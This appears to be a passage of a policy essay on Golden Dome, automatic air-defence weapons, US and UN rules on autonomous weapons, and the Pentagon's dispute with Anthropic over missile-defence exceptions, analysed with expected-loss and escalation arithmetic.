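Trump's order of 27 January 2025 revived interception from orbit as part of a much larger system. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* describes a plan for satellites to track missiles from launch to impact, interceptors in orbit, more interceptors on land and at sea, and a communications network to connect them. The system would defend the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any enemy, including Russia and China. The Atlantic Council argues that cheaper launches and better sensors and computing have made such a shield far more feasible than in the 1980s.

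That is true of the number of satellites a government can afford, but cheaper launches do not lengthen a missile's burn time, and better sensors can save only part of the first 45 or 65 seconds.

General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the programme, plans two stages. The first, due in 2028, would protect against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", and the full version would follow by 2035. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could be little more than the existing interceptors in Alaska with extra Patriot and other batteries. If so, it would rely on interceptors that hit warheads in space or near their targets, and would not yet have to intercept missiles during the short boost phase.

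Twelve companies have agreements with the Space Force, worth up to $3.2 billion, to build prototype orbital interceptors by 2028. The first large tests, in the summer of 2026, concentrated on software and on the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). A consortium of nine companies is guiding the development of the command network. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said the programme wanted "to learn where failure is". Such tests are useful, but they don't remove Parnas's objection, because the testers still have to guess how an enemy would attack.

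Funding is also uncertain. The Pentagon projects a budget of $180 billion, whereas the Congressional Budget Office has estimated a cost of more than $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein said that this estimate does not reflect what he is building. In August he warned that work could stop in October if Congress did not find a way to continue the funding (Breaking Defense, *If funding falters, ‘there’s no Golden Dome,’ Guetlein warns*, 2026). The administration was still pressing for the money that autumn.

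### Who changes the setting

At a conference on 14 September 2026, Guetlein said the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and that, as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation".

One good reason to vary the level of automation is that the same alarm is more likely to be right in war than in peacetime. Suppose that in peacetime one rocket launch in 10,000 is an attack, and the computer wrongly labels 1 per cent of harmless launches as attacks. Even if it never misses a real attack, only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be right. But if fifty missiles rise together during a war, a person adds little by checking whether they are satellite launches.

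A mistaken shot could also do far more harm than destroying a rocket, because Chinese or Russian leaders might take it for the start of a war. A warhead that reaches a large city might kill a million people, which would make L in the expected-loss rule a million. If a mistaken shot carried a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that killed 100 million people, C would also be a million, and the defenders should fire only if they were at least 50 per cent certain of an attack. These numbers are invented, but they show that a large L does not by itself justify firing at every doubtful launch.

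Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, object that Guetlein described a slider without deciding who moves it. Somebody has to decide whether the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take on its own, and what it does with a track that could be a launch or debris. They also ask what happens if an enemy learns what moves the slider. In their view, these are questions of authority, which nuclear forces have settled through doctrine and law rather than software. They searched the contracts awarded so far for the rules that would connect sensors to weapons, and found none.

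Their objection is strongest for the boost phase. If the system starts in its peacetime setting and an attack comes without warning, the first missiles could burn out before anybody changes the setting. The programme could let the computer change it, but that would already give the computer control over when human permission is needed. Otherwise people have to change the setting before the attack, based on intelligence, or accept a slower response at the start.

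According to the American Physical Society's figures, a constellation of 16,000 interceptors could counter ten Hwasong-18 missiles if no time were allowed for a decision before firing. If approving each shot took 30 seconds, the same constellation could counter only about four.

Several triggers for automatic operation are possible, and an enemy could exploit each of them. If the system became automatic above a certain number of launches, an enemy could set it off with cheap decoys or stay just below the threshold. A rule based on location could help where the United States knows the positions of silos, but it would not cover mobile missiles, which have no fixed launch site. Stein and colleagues count 110 silos in one Chinese field with a radius of about 25 km, and a rocket from the middle of it is unlikely to carry a satellite. But Russia's Dnepr space rocket used the first two stages of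 the SS-18 missile and flew from the same silos, so neither its location nor its flame would have distinguished it from an attack.

The least bad arrangement is probably for senior officials to raise the level of automation only during a crisis, for named areas and a limited time. In peacetime, when a mistaken automatic shot would be hardest to excuse, a person would still have to approve each shot. If nobody did so quickly enough, a lone missile would get past the orbital interceptors. It would still have more than 20 minutes to fly, so crews on the ground could try to intercept it, but the American Physical Society rates the existing defences against ICBMs as poor.

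In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI software that combines video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on space and missile threats. Military Times reports that the software should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Getting results in two seconds instead of five would let an interceptor fly another 12 km, which would reduce the number of satellites needed against a Hwasong-18 by about 5 per cent.

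The software is supposed to attach a confidence score to each alert and to work with an analyst in the loop, a person on the loop or no person. The office has therefore left the level of human control to the user. A score of 99 per cent is hard to interpret because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another. Engineers can check the score against tests and simulations but not against real attacks, which is the same problem Parnas raised.

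### Ninety seconds

Golden Dome also featured in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic would not allow the government to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wanted permission for all lawful uses and used a missile attack as an example to argue his case.

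*Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) first reported the exchange. In early December 2025, Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a defence official said instead that the threat was an ICBM, that the meeting took place in January, and that Amodei's reply amounted to "You could call us and we'd work it out."

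Anthropic called this account "patently false". A spokesman said every version of the contract language the company had proposed allowed its models to support missile defence. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view told Albergotti that the company had offered an exception for missile defence, and Amodei repeated at a February meeting with the Pentagon that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate this task.

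Michael's own accounts partly support the company. In a podcast quoted in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he described a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond, and recalled Anthropic's answer as "OK, we'll give you an exception for that." He told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic answered "maybe" and asked to be called each time. He said 20 people in the room could confirm this, but the article quotes none of them.

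Both sides therefore agree that Anthropic was willing to discuss an exception for missile defence, but they disagree about whether the Pentagon would have had to ask before using it. The draft contracts would be better evidence than anyone's memory of the conversation. If Anthropic did want a telephone call during an attack, Michael was right to reject it, because nobody could make that call and still intercept the missile.

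Michael's broader reason for refusing exceptions was that he could not predict everything the military might need over the next 20 years. He reached that conclusion after raising one scenario after another, including a swarm of drones. The talks failed, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company has fought the designation in court with mixed results.

### How far the example reaches

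The 90 seconds are realistic for one stage of an attack, but not for a whole attack. To protect Alaska, an interceptor would have to reach a Hwasong-18 within 100 seconds, and the interceptor would spend most of that time in flight. A missile at five times the speed of sound, the speed in the Pirate Wires article, would need more than an hour and a half to cross the Pacific. Michael also said it was impractical to put people in space to aim and fire. They could do this from the ground, because a signal from low orbit arrives in a fraction of a second, but the obstacle is the time a person needs to judge what the signal means.

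Michael called an automatic response low-risk because it would take place in space and would target only "something that's trying to get you". That description fits a warhead already falling towards an American city, but in the boost phase the defenders may not yet know whether the rocket is part of an attack. The American Physical Society adds that a warhead can survive the destruction of its rocket and come down in a country that has no part in the war. The Pentagon has said that a person will stay in the loop for every decision to use nuclear weapons, but this would not cover Golden Dome's orbital interceptors, which would destroy missiles by ramming them rather than with nuclear warheads.

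Within those limits, the example supports automatic fire against missiles but little else, because it combines a very short time to respond, a huge loss from holding fire and a target that a machine can recognise from its path. Usually none of these conditions applies to a drone that searches a town for enemy fighters. Michael's other favourite case, a laser that protects sleeping soldiers from drones, falls in between. The soldiers may have little time, but the military's own laser has already shot down one of the border agency's drones. Michael said that the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to the risk, so he accepts that a good case for autonomy in one setting does not justify it in others.

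His argument against relying on exceptions is stronger. A list of permitted uses will miss situations that nobody foresaw, and officers cannot renegotiate a contract in the middle of a battle. That is a reason for the government to set the limits instead of a supplier, and it would apply equally to software that never fires a weapon. It does not answer Amodei's stated objection, which was that current AI systems were not dependable enough to power autonomous weapons without putting troops and civilians at risk.

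The example also doesn't require a language model. Safeguard's computer selected targets and interceptors in 1975, and Phalanx, Patriot and Iron Dome have all fired in combat without one. Michael told Pirate Wires that AI might distinguish a decoy from a missile and choose a weapon to suit the trajectory. Those tasks use measurements of heat, shape and movement. Engineers can build smaller, specialised programs for them and test each program on the same data thousands of times. The published accounts don't explain what Claude would add during the 90 seconds.

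A language model could be more useful before a launch. The Defense Innovation Unit wants software that can take in classified intelligence reports as well as radar data, and a language model is well suited to summarising the reports. Officials could use the summaries to decide whether a crisis is serious enough to let the interceptors fire automatically. They would probably have hours to decide, enough time to check the summaries against the original reports.

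## How rules on autonomous weapons treat air defence

An orbital interceptor that fired without a person's approval would be an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, as is a Phalanx gun in automatic mode. American policy treats the gun far more leniently than it would the interceptor. American warships had carried Phalanx for more than 30 years when the Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. UN talks on the subject began two years later. Many armed forces already relied on such weapons when officials began working on these rules.

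### The American exemption

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive neither bans such weapons nor requires a person in the loop. Unless an exemption applies, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar panel must approve it again before it enters service.

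The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) exempts some air defence weapons from senior review. The exemption covers weapons that operators supervise and that fire at equipment rather than people, in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapon must defend either a crewed installation from a fixed position or the crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft that carries it. Phalanx on a ship, its trailer-mounted version at a base, and Trophy on a tank fit this description.

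The exemption covers only the senior review. The weapon must still allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", pass a legal review, and go through realistic tests against an enemy who takes countermeasures. If it can't finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions. Its displays must make sense to trained operators, who need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The people who use it remain bound by the law of war and their rules of engagement.

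These requirements address the right faults. Tests before 2003 showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crews did not learn this in training. But when a weapon is exempt, the armed service that wants it does most of the checking.

The directive requires that operators be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it sets no minimum time for them to intervene. Even Trophy seems to meet this supervision requirement, although its crew has no time to stop a shot.

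The restriction to equipment also allows these weapons to target crewed aircraft. The 2012 version barred them from selecting humans as targets, but a jet is equipment even if its crew dies with it. The exemption therefore depends on the type of attack under way, although what else might be in the sky matters just as much to the case for automatic fire.

In 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This extension is harder to justify because L in the expected-loss rule is then only the value of the equipment, so even a small chance of hitting a crewed aircraft should be enough reason to hold fire.

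Patriot fits the exemption less clearly than Phalanx, because a battery that can hit aircraft tens of kilometres away defends more than itself. Orbital interceptors don't fit it on a plain reading, so they would need senior review or a waiver from the deputy secretary of defence for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit such waivers and make its reviews transparent, and noted that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency.

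In June 2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about September, to update the directive, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommended clearer definitions, partly because the directive does not specify how tightly an operator must define a group of targets.

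The Pentagon had meanwhile revised its general doctrine on choosing targets. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Phalanx and Patriot have autonomously selected and struck targets for decades, so the official's statement can be true only if "AI" means recent software.

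### What counts as an autonomous weapon at the UN

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states, any of which can block a decision. On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on "elements of an instrument", a non-binding text that could become the basis of a treaty.

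An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. It explicitly included weapons whose operators set the target criteria beforehand and weapons that only destroy objects, so it clearly covered Phalanx. The final definition looks narrower. It requires the weapon to be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", as the legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

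This wording probably covers guns that shoot at missiles, even though a missile has no crew. According to the automatic United Nations transcript of the session, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained before the group adopted the definition that the words "is capable of" apply to all of it, including the manner of engagement. He also said that the group had not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose. Phalanx's computer treats a crewed aircraft that passes its tests as a target, just as it does a missile, so the gun is capable of killing people whatever its designers intended. By the same reasoning, Patriot and Aegis also count. A weapon that could fire only at missiles would be harder to classify, because any deaths would come from debris or stray rounds.

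A definition based on capability applies whatever mode the operator selects, so under the chair's reading a Phalanx in stand-by is still an autonomous weapon. Just Security, however, argues that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone, and gives the example of a drone that could attack by itself but whose operators reportedly approve each strike.

The chair also distinguished between a group of targets that people have picked and a class of targets within which the machine chooses. An officer who orders a battery to destroy six particular missiles on the screen has picked a group. An officer who switches on automatic mode against ballistic missiles has only named a class, and naming a class does not exclude the weapon from the definition.

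Networks are harder to classify. The December 2025 draft referred to a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components, whereas the final text requires only that they operate together. Sari thinks the final wording could cover any radar or computer that might contribute to an attack, and that states might then have to review its legality as part of a weapon. In the US Army's new air defence network, one battery's radar can guide another's interceptors, so the "weapon" could change from one shot to the next. The broader wording is useful because a wrong label can originate anywhere in a network, and a review of the launcher alone would miss it.

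### What the text would change for air defence

A weapon can meet this definition and still be legal. The December draft prohibited weapons that nobody could use in line with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and others in armed conflict. It also prohibited using a weapon whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as that law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it asked states to ensure human judgement and control by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and by making sure that people could deactivate the weapon in time.

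Most existing air defences could operate under these terms. With a limit on the number of engagements, stopping after the tenth missile in a saturation attack might be fatal, but the draft let each state set the number. Under the draft, a system also should not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. That would count against letting Golden Dome's computer decide when to proceed without human approval.

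Turkey stated for the record that it did not read the final version of this rule as preventing autonomous self-protection within limits a person had already authorised. Under that reading, the rule does not restrict ships' guns, but it would not clearly allow a system to widen those limits during an attack.

The final negotiations weakened the text. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that on 3 September the chair dropped a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, a Greek-language summary of a Washington Post report, lists further losses identified by Human Rights Watch, including references to design and development, and to whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

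These cuts matter for air defence because several of its worst errors began in design. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad long before a crew in Kuwait had to rely on them. A rule that covers only the use of such a weapon applies after these errors have been built in.

### Where the major states stand

The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, reports that American delegates rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, arguing that no fixed standard can suit every weapon and mission. Mako and Al-Thani add that a defensive system against drones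 may need less real-time human input than an attack drone over a city.

They also doubt that a flexible standard will hold up in a long war. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli program that recommended people in Gaza as targets. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. These officers were not responding to an incoming missile, so approval can become nominal because of the number of targets as well as their speed.

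Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law was enough and that each state should decide how to keep control, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. China supported further rule-making by consensus. Its 2018 position paper had said that one of the basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon is that it cannot be stopped once it has started. Hardly any air defence system meets that criterion, because crews can switch the systems off.

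Britain and France accepted the chair's compromise, although France stressed that it was not a treaty. Austria said the result was well below its expectations and that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. Austria, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed negotiations on a binding instrument.

The review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without such a mandate. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure forced several meetings to be cancelled that week. Under the compromise, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.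 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, regretted the outcome. It noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in October, in a UN General Assembly committee. That committee can adopt a resolution by majority vote, but decisions under the convention require consensus, so that support could not produce a mandate in Geneva.

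### The Red Cross limits and the ship's gun

Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For all others, it proposes limits on the kinds of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present. It would also require supervision by people who can intervene in time.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", and its first example is missiles. A bus is a military objective while it carries soldiers but may be civilian again by the time a weapon strikes it. A missile never stops being military, so a person does not have to keep checking its status. This is one of the strongest legal reasons to treat missile defence differently from most other uses of autonomy.

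The table applies the proposals to Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode, using the evidence and examples from earlier sections.

| Proposal | Phalanx on a warship | Patriot on land |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable effects | Mostly, but it has fired at falling wreckage and at chaff | Less so; it has fired at a missile that did not exist |
| No targeting of people | Met; its criteria describe fast objects | Met in the same sense |
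| Only targets that are military by nature | Met for missiles, but other aircraft can pass its tests | Met for missiles, but depends on correct classification |
| Short duration | Up to the crew | Up to the crew |
| Small area | Met; effective range is about 1.5 km | Not met; it can reach tens of kilometres |
| Few engagements | Met; a full magazine lasts about 20 seconds | Limited by the interceptors on its launchers |
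| No civilians nearby | Usually met at sea, less so in port | Often not met |
| Time to intervene | 6 to 20 seconds if it finds the missile at 8 km, otherwise perhaps none | About 5 seconds before launch against a ballistic missile; the crew can also abort in flight |

Phalanx at sea meets most of the proposed rules on autonomous weapons because its range is short and the sea around it is usually empty. The crew has to meet the rest by using automatic mode only for short periods and watching the gun while it is on. Whether Patriot meets the rules depends much more on how its crew operates it.

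The proposals would do little to prevent friendly fire. They would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, and a friendly fighter is such an object. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 would therefore not have breached this limit, although narrower criteria might have prevented one of them.

Limits on area and duration reinforce each other. Suppose f harmless aircraft come within a weapon's reach each hour, the weapon stays in automatic mode for t hours, and it mistakenly fires on each aircraft with probability q. The expected number of mistakes is then f × t × q. Reducing the area lowers f, while narrower criteria and better supervision lower q.

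Patriot's two mistakes in 41,000 sorties in 2003 give a rough value for q. At that rate, a battery that ten friendly aircraft pass every hour would make about 0.35 mistakes on average in 30 days of continuous automatic operation, or 0.03 if it used automatic mode for only two hours a day. This reduction is worthwhile only if the battery is in automatic mode when an attack comes. The *Stark*'s Phalanx was in stand-by when the Exocets arrived, so it posed no danger to aircraft but gave the ship's crew no protection.

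### Has air defence lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts argue that air defence has already set a bad precedent. They say human control in these systems has become "meaningless" in two senses. In particular decisions, operators cannot deliberate because the system is too fast, complex and demanding. Over decades, armed forces have also handed one task after another to machines, leaving people with a role that is both minimal and impossibly complex. Governments never openly decided that this was enough control, but their practice has made it seem normal. Bode and Watts fear that this unspoken norm will undercut any standard diplomats agree on.

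Their evidence is a catalogue of 28 systems and a study of four cases: Iran Air 655, Ukraine Airlines 752, the Patriot shootdowns, and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. From these they derive three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must:

- understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak
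- know enough about the situation around them
- be able to question the machine's choice instead of trusting it too much

Operators must also be able to abort an attack. Bode and Watts want international law to require all this when a weapon is used, because they think the interaction between operator and machine matters more than control during design.

The three conditions fit the failures well. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of them, because it was nearly isolated and had not been trained to recognise the computer's weaknesses or question its output. The *Gettysburg*'s crew also fell short on all three in 2024, after the study appeared.

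But Bode and Watts chose their cases because something had gone wrong, so it is hard to say how much the conditions matter. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 engagements, ten might end in disaster, all with the conditions missing. If the conditions were also missing in 900 of the 990 successes, crews without them would have gone wrong in 10 of 910 engagements, or 1.1 per cent. If they were missing in only 100 of the successes, the rate would be 10 in 110, or 9 per cent. Studying only the ten disasters would not show which rate was correct.

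Bode and Watts do not count successful interceptions, and for most systems nobody outside the armed forces could. Partial counts vary by system. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 were mistakes, while Iron Dome has destroyed thousands of rockets with few known mistakes. The catalogue is also better evidence of what a system can do than of how its crew normally uses it, because open sources give less detail about operating modes.

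Not all four cases show automation weakening human control. The *Vincennes*'s computers had the airliner's correct altitude, but its officers did not use it. The Buk crew has never publicly explained why it fired.

None of this refutes the claim about norms. A crew that approves a shot it cannot judge has no more control when the shot is correct than when it is wrong, and it often takes an accident for governments to publish enough detail to show whether the crew could judge the shot. The four cases are good evidence that crews approve shots they cannot judge, but the cases cannot show how often this happens.

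The idea that the norm is unspoken is less convincing, because the Pentagon wrote its acceptance of supervised automatic defence into a public directive in 2012 and Turkey stated its view on self-protection in an open UN meeting. Armed forces have also tightened control after losing their own people. The US Air Force stopped Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, and the Army later added a setting that requires consent for each shot. Bode and Watts acknowledge some changes in tactics but see no fundamental rethinking, which is fair because both measures left Patriot's automatic mode in place.

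### Control by rules set in advance

The opposing view is that these same weapons show how armed forces can use autonomy lawfully within narrow bounds. On this view, people control an automatic gun in advance, when they decide what it may fire at, where and for how long. Sari (2026) argues in a working paper that people progressively narrow the possible targets through operational and legal criteria, so even a genuinely autonomous weapon does not identify and select its targets entirely by itself.

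Decisions made in advance can be better than decisions made in seconds, as Hill's separation of fighters and guns showed in 1944. An operator who has ten seconds to approve a shot has more say over that shot than someone who sets the rules beforehand, but much less time to think.

The legal duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object that the weapon engages, and Sari does not conclude that writing good criteria is enough to meet it. He divides the duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and singling out the individual target. The duty also applies to defensive fire, because the main treaty on the conduct of hostilities, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, defines an "attack" as violence against an enemy, whether offensive or defensive.

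With Phalanx, people can decide beforehand that a very fast object heading for the ship is a missile and therefore a lawful target, and they can test whether the radar measures speed correctly. Only the machine can establish that the object now approaching fits the description. That is acceptable if nearly everything that fits the description is a missile.

Whether a system's targeting criteria are reasonable depends on where it is used, so they can become reckless without any change to the software. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles might have been defensible against an enemy that fired many of them, but not in Iraq, where most of what flew was friendly.

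Control in advance therefore needs a person who keeps checking whether the assumptions still hold and can switch the weapon off if they do not. This comes close to Bode and Watts's conditions, but the person who must meet them is the commander who sets the mode and reviews it every few hours, rather than an operator with five seconds to judge a missile. This seems more realistic for ballistic and sea-skimming missiles. For aircraft and slow drones, the operator usually has time to meet the conditions too, and a commander who relies only on advance rules gives up a check that would be easy to keep.

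### Two automatic defences facing each other

Automatic weapons might kill people by mistake, and they might also draw two countries into a war that neither wants. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that if two forces of autonomous weapons watched each other at close range, one false alarm could set off an exchange of fire before any person understood what was happening. They compared this with sudden stock market crashes in which trading programs react to one another.

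Suppose that each automatic shot by one side provokes an average of g automatic shots by the other. If g is less than 1, the exchange dies out after an average of 1/(1 − g) shots, which is two if g is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If g is greater than 1, the exchange tends to grow until somebody switches the weapons off or the ammunition runs out. With g at 1.5 and ten seconds between replies, the sixth round of replies would average about 11 shots and come one minute after the first shot, when a president would barely have heard of the incident.

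For a weapon like Phalanx, g is close to zero. Its rounds fall into the sea within a few kilometres, and no other ship's defences would normally treat them as an attack. Phalanx stops firing when nothing is approaching. A successful interception can give leaders more time, because a government is under less pressure to retaliate if its sailors are unhurt. The 37 deaths on the *Stark* could have created pressure to retaliate if the attacker had been an enemy.

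The risk rises with range, because a missile that can hit an aircraft 70 km away can also cross a border, and another country's radar might take it for an attack. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów during a Russian bombardment of Ukraine, and early reports suggested that Russia had struck a NATO member. By the next day Polish and NATO leaders had concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile. They had hours to investigate because no Polish system had fired back automatically.

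Even tracking a target can provoke an attack. In 2003 an American pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to his F-16. The pilot chose to fire, but an automatic system programmed to attack hostile radars could have responded faster and been less likely to hold fire.

Whether a shot counts as defensive also depends on how the other side sees it. Destroying a missile in flight kills nobody and responds to an attack that has already begun, but a country whose crewed aircraft is shot down by mistake sees that as an attack. Golden Dome's orbital interceptors would be defensive in purpose, but they would strike rockets rising over Russia or China, possibly before anyone knew what the rockets carried.

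The text that states agreed in September does little about this danger. According to Politis, negotiators narrowed its scope from international law as a whole to humanitarian law, which governs conduct once an armed conflict exists. Whether a shot amounts to starting one is mainly a matter for the UN Charter. A more useful precedent may be the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which barred the two navies from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. Rival navies could similarly tell each other how close an aircraft may come before an automatic gun might fire.
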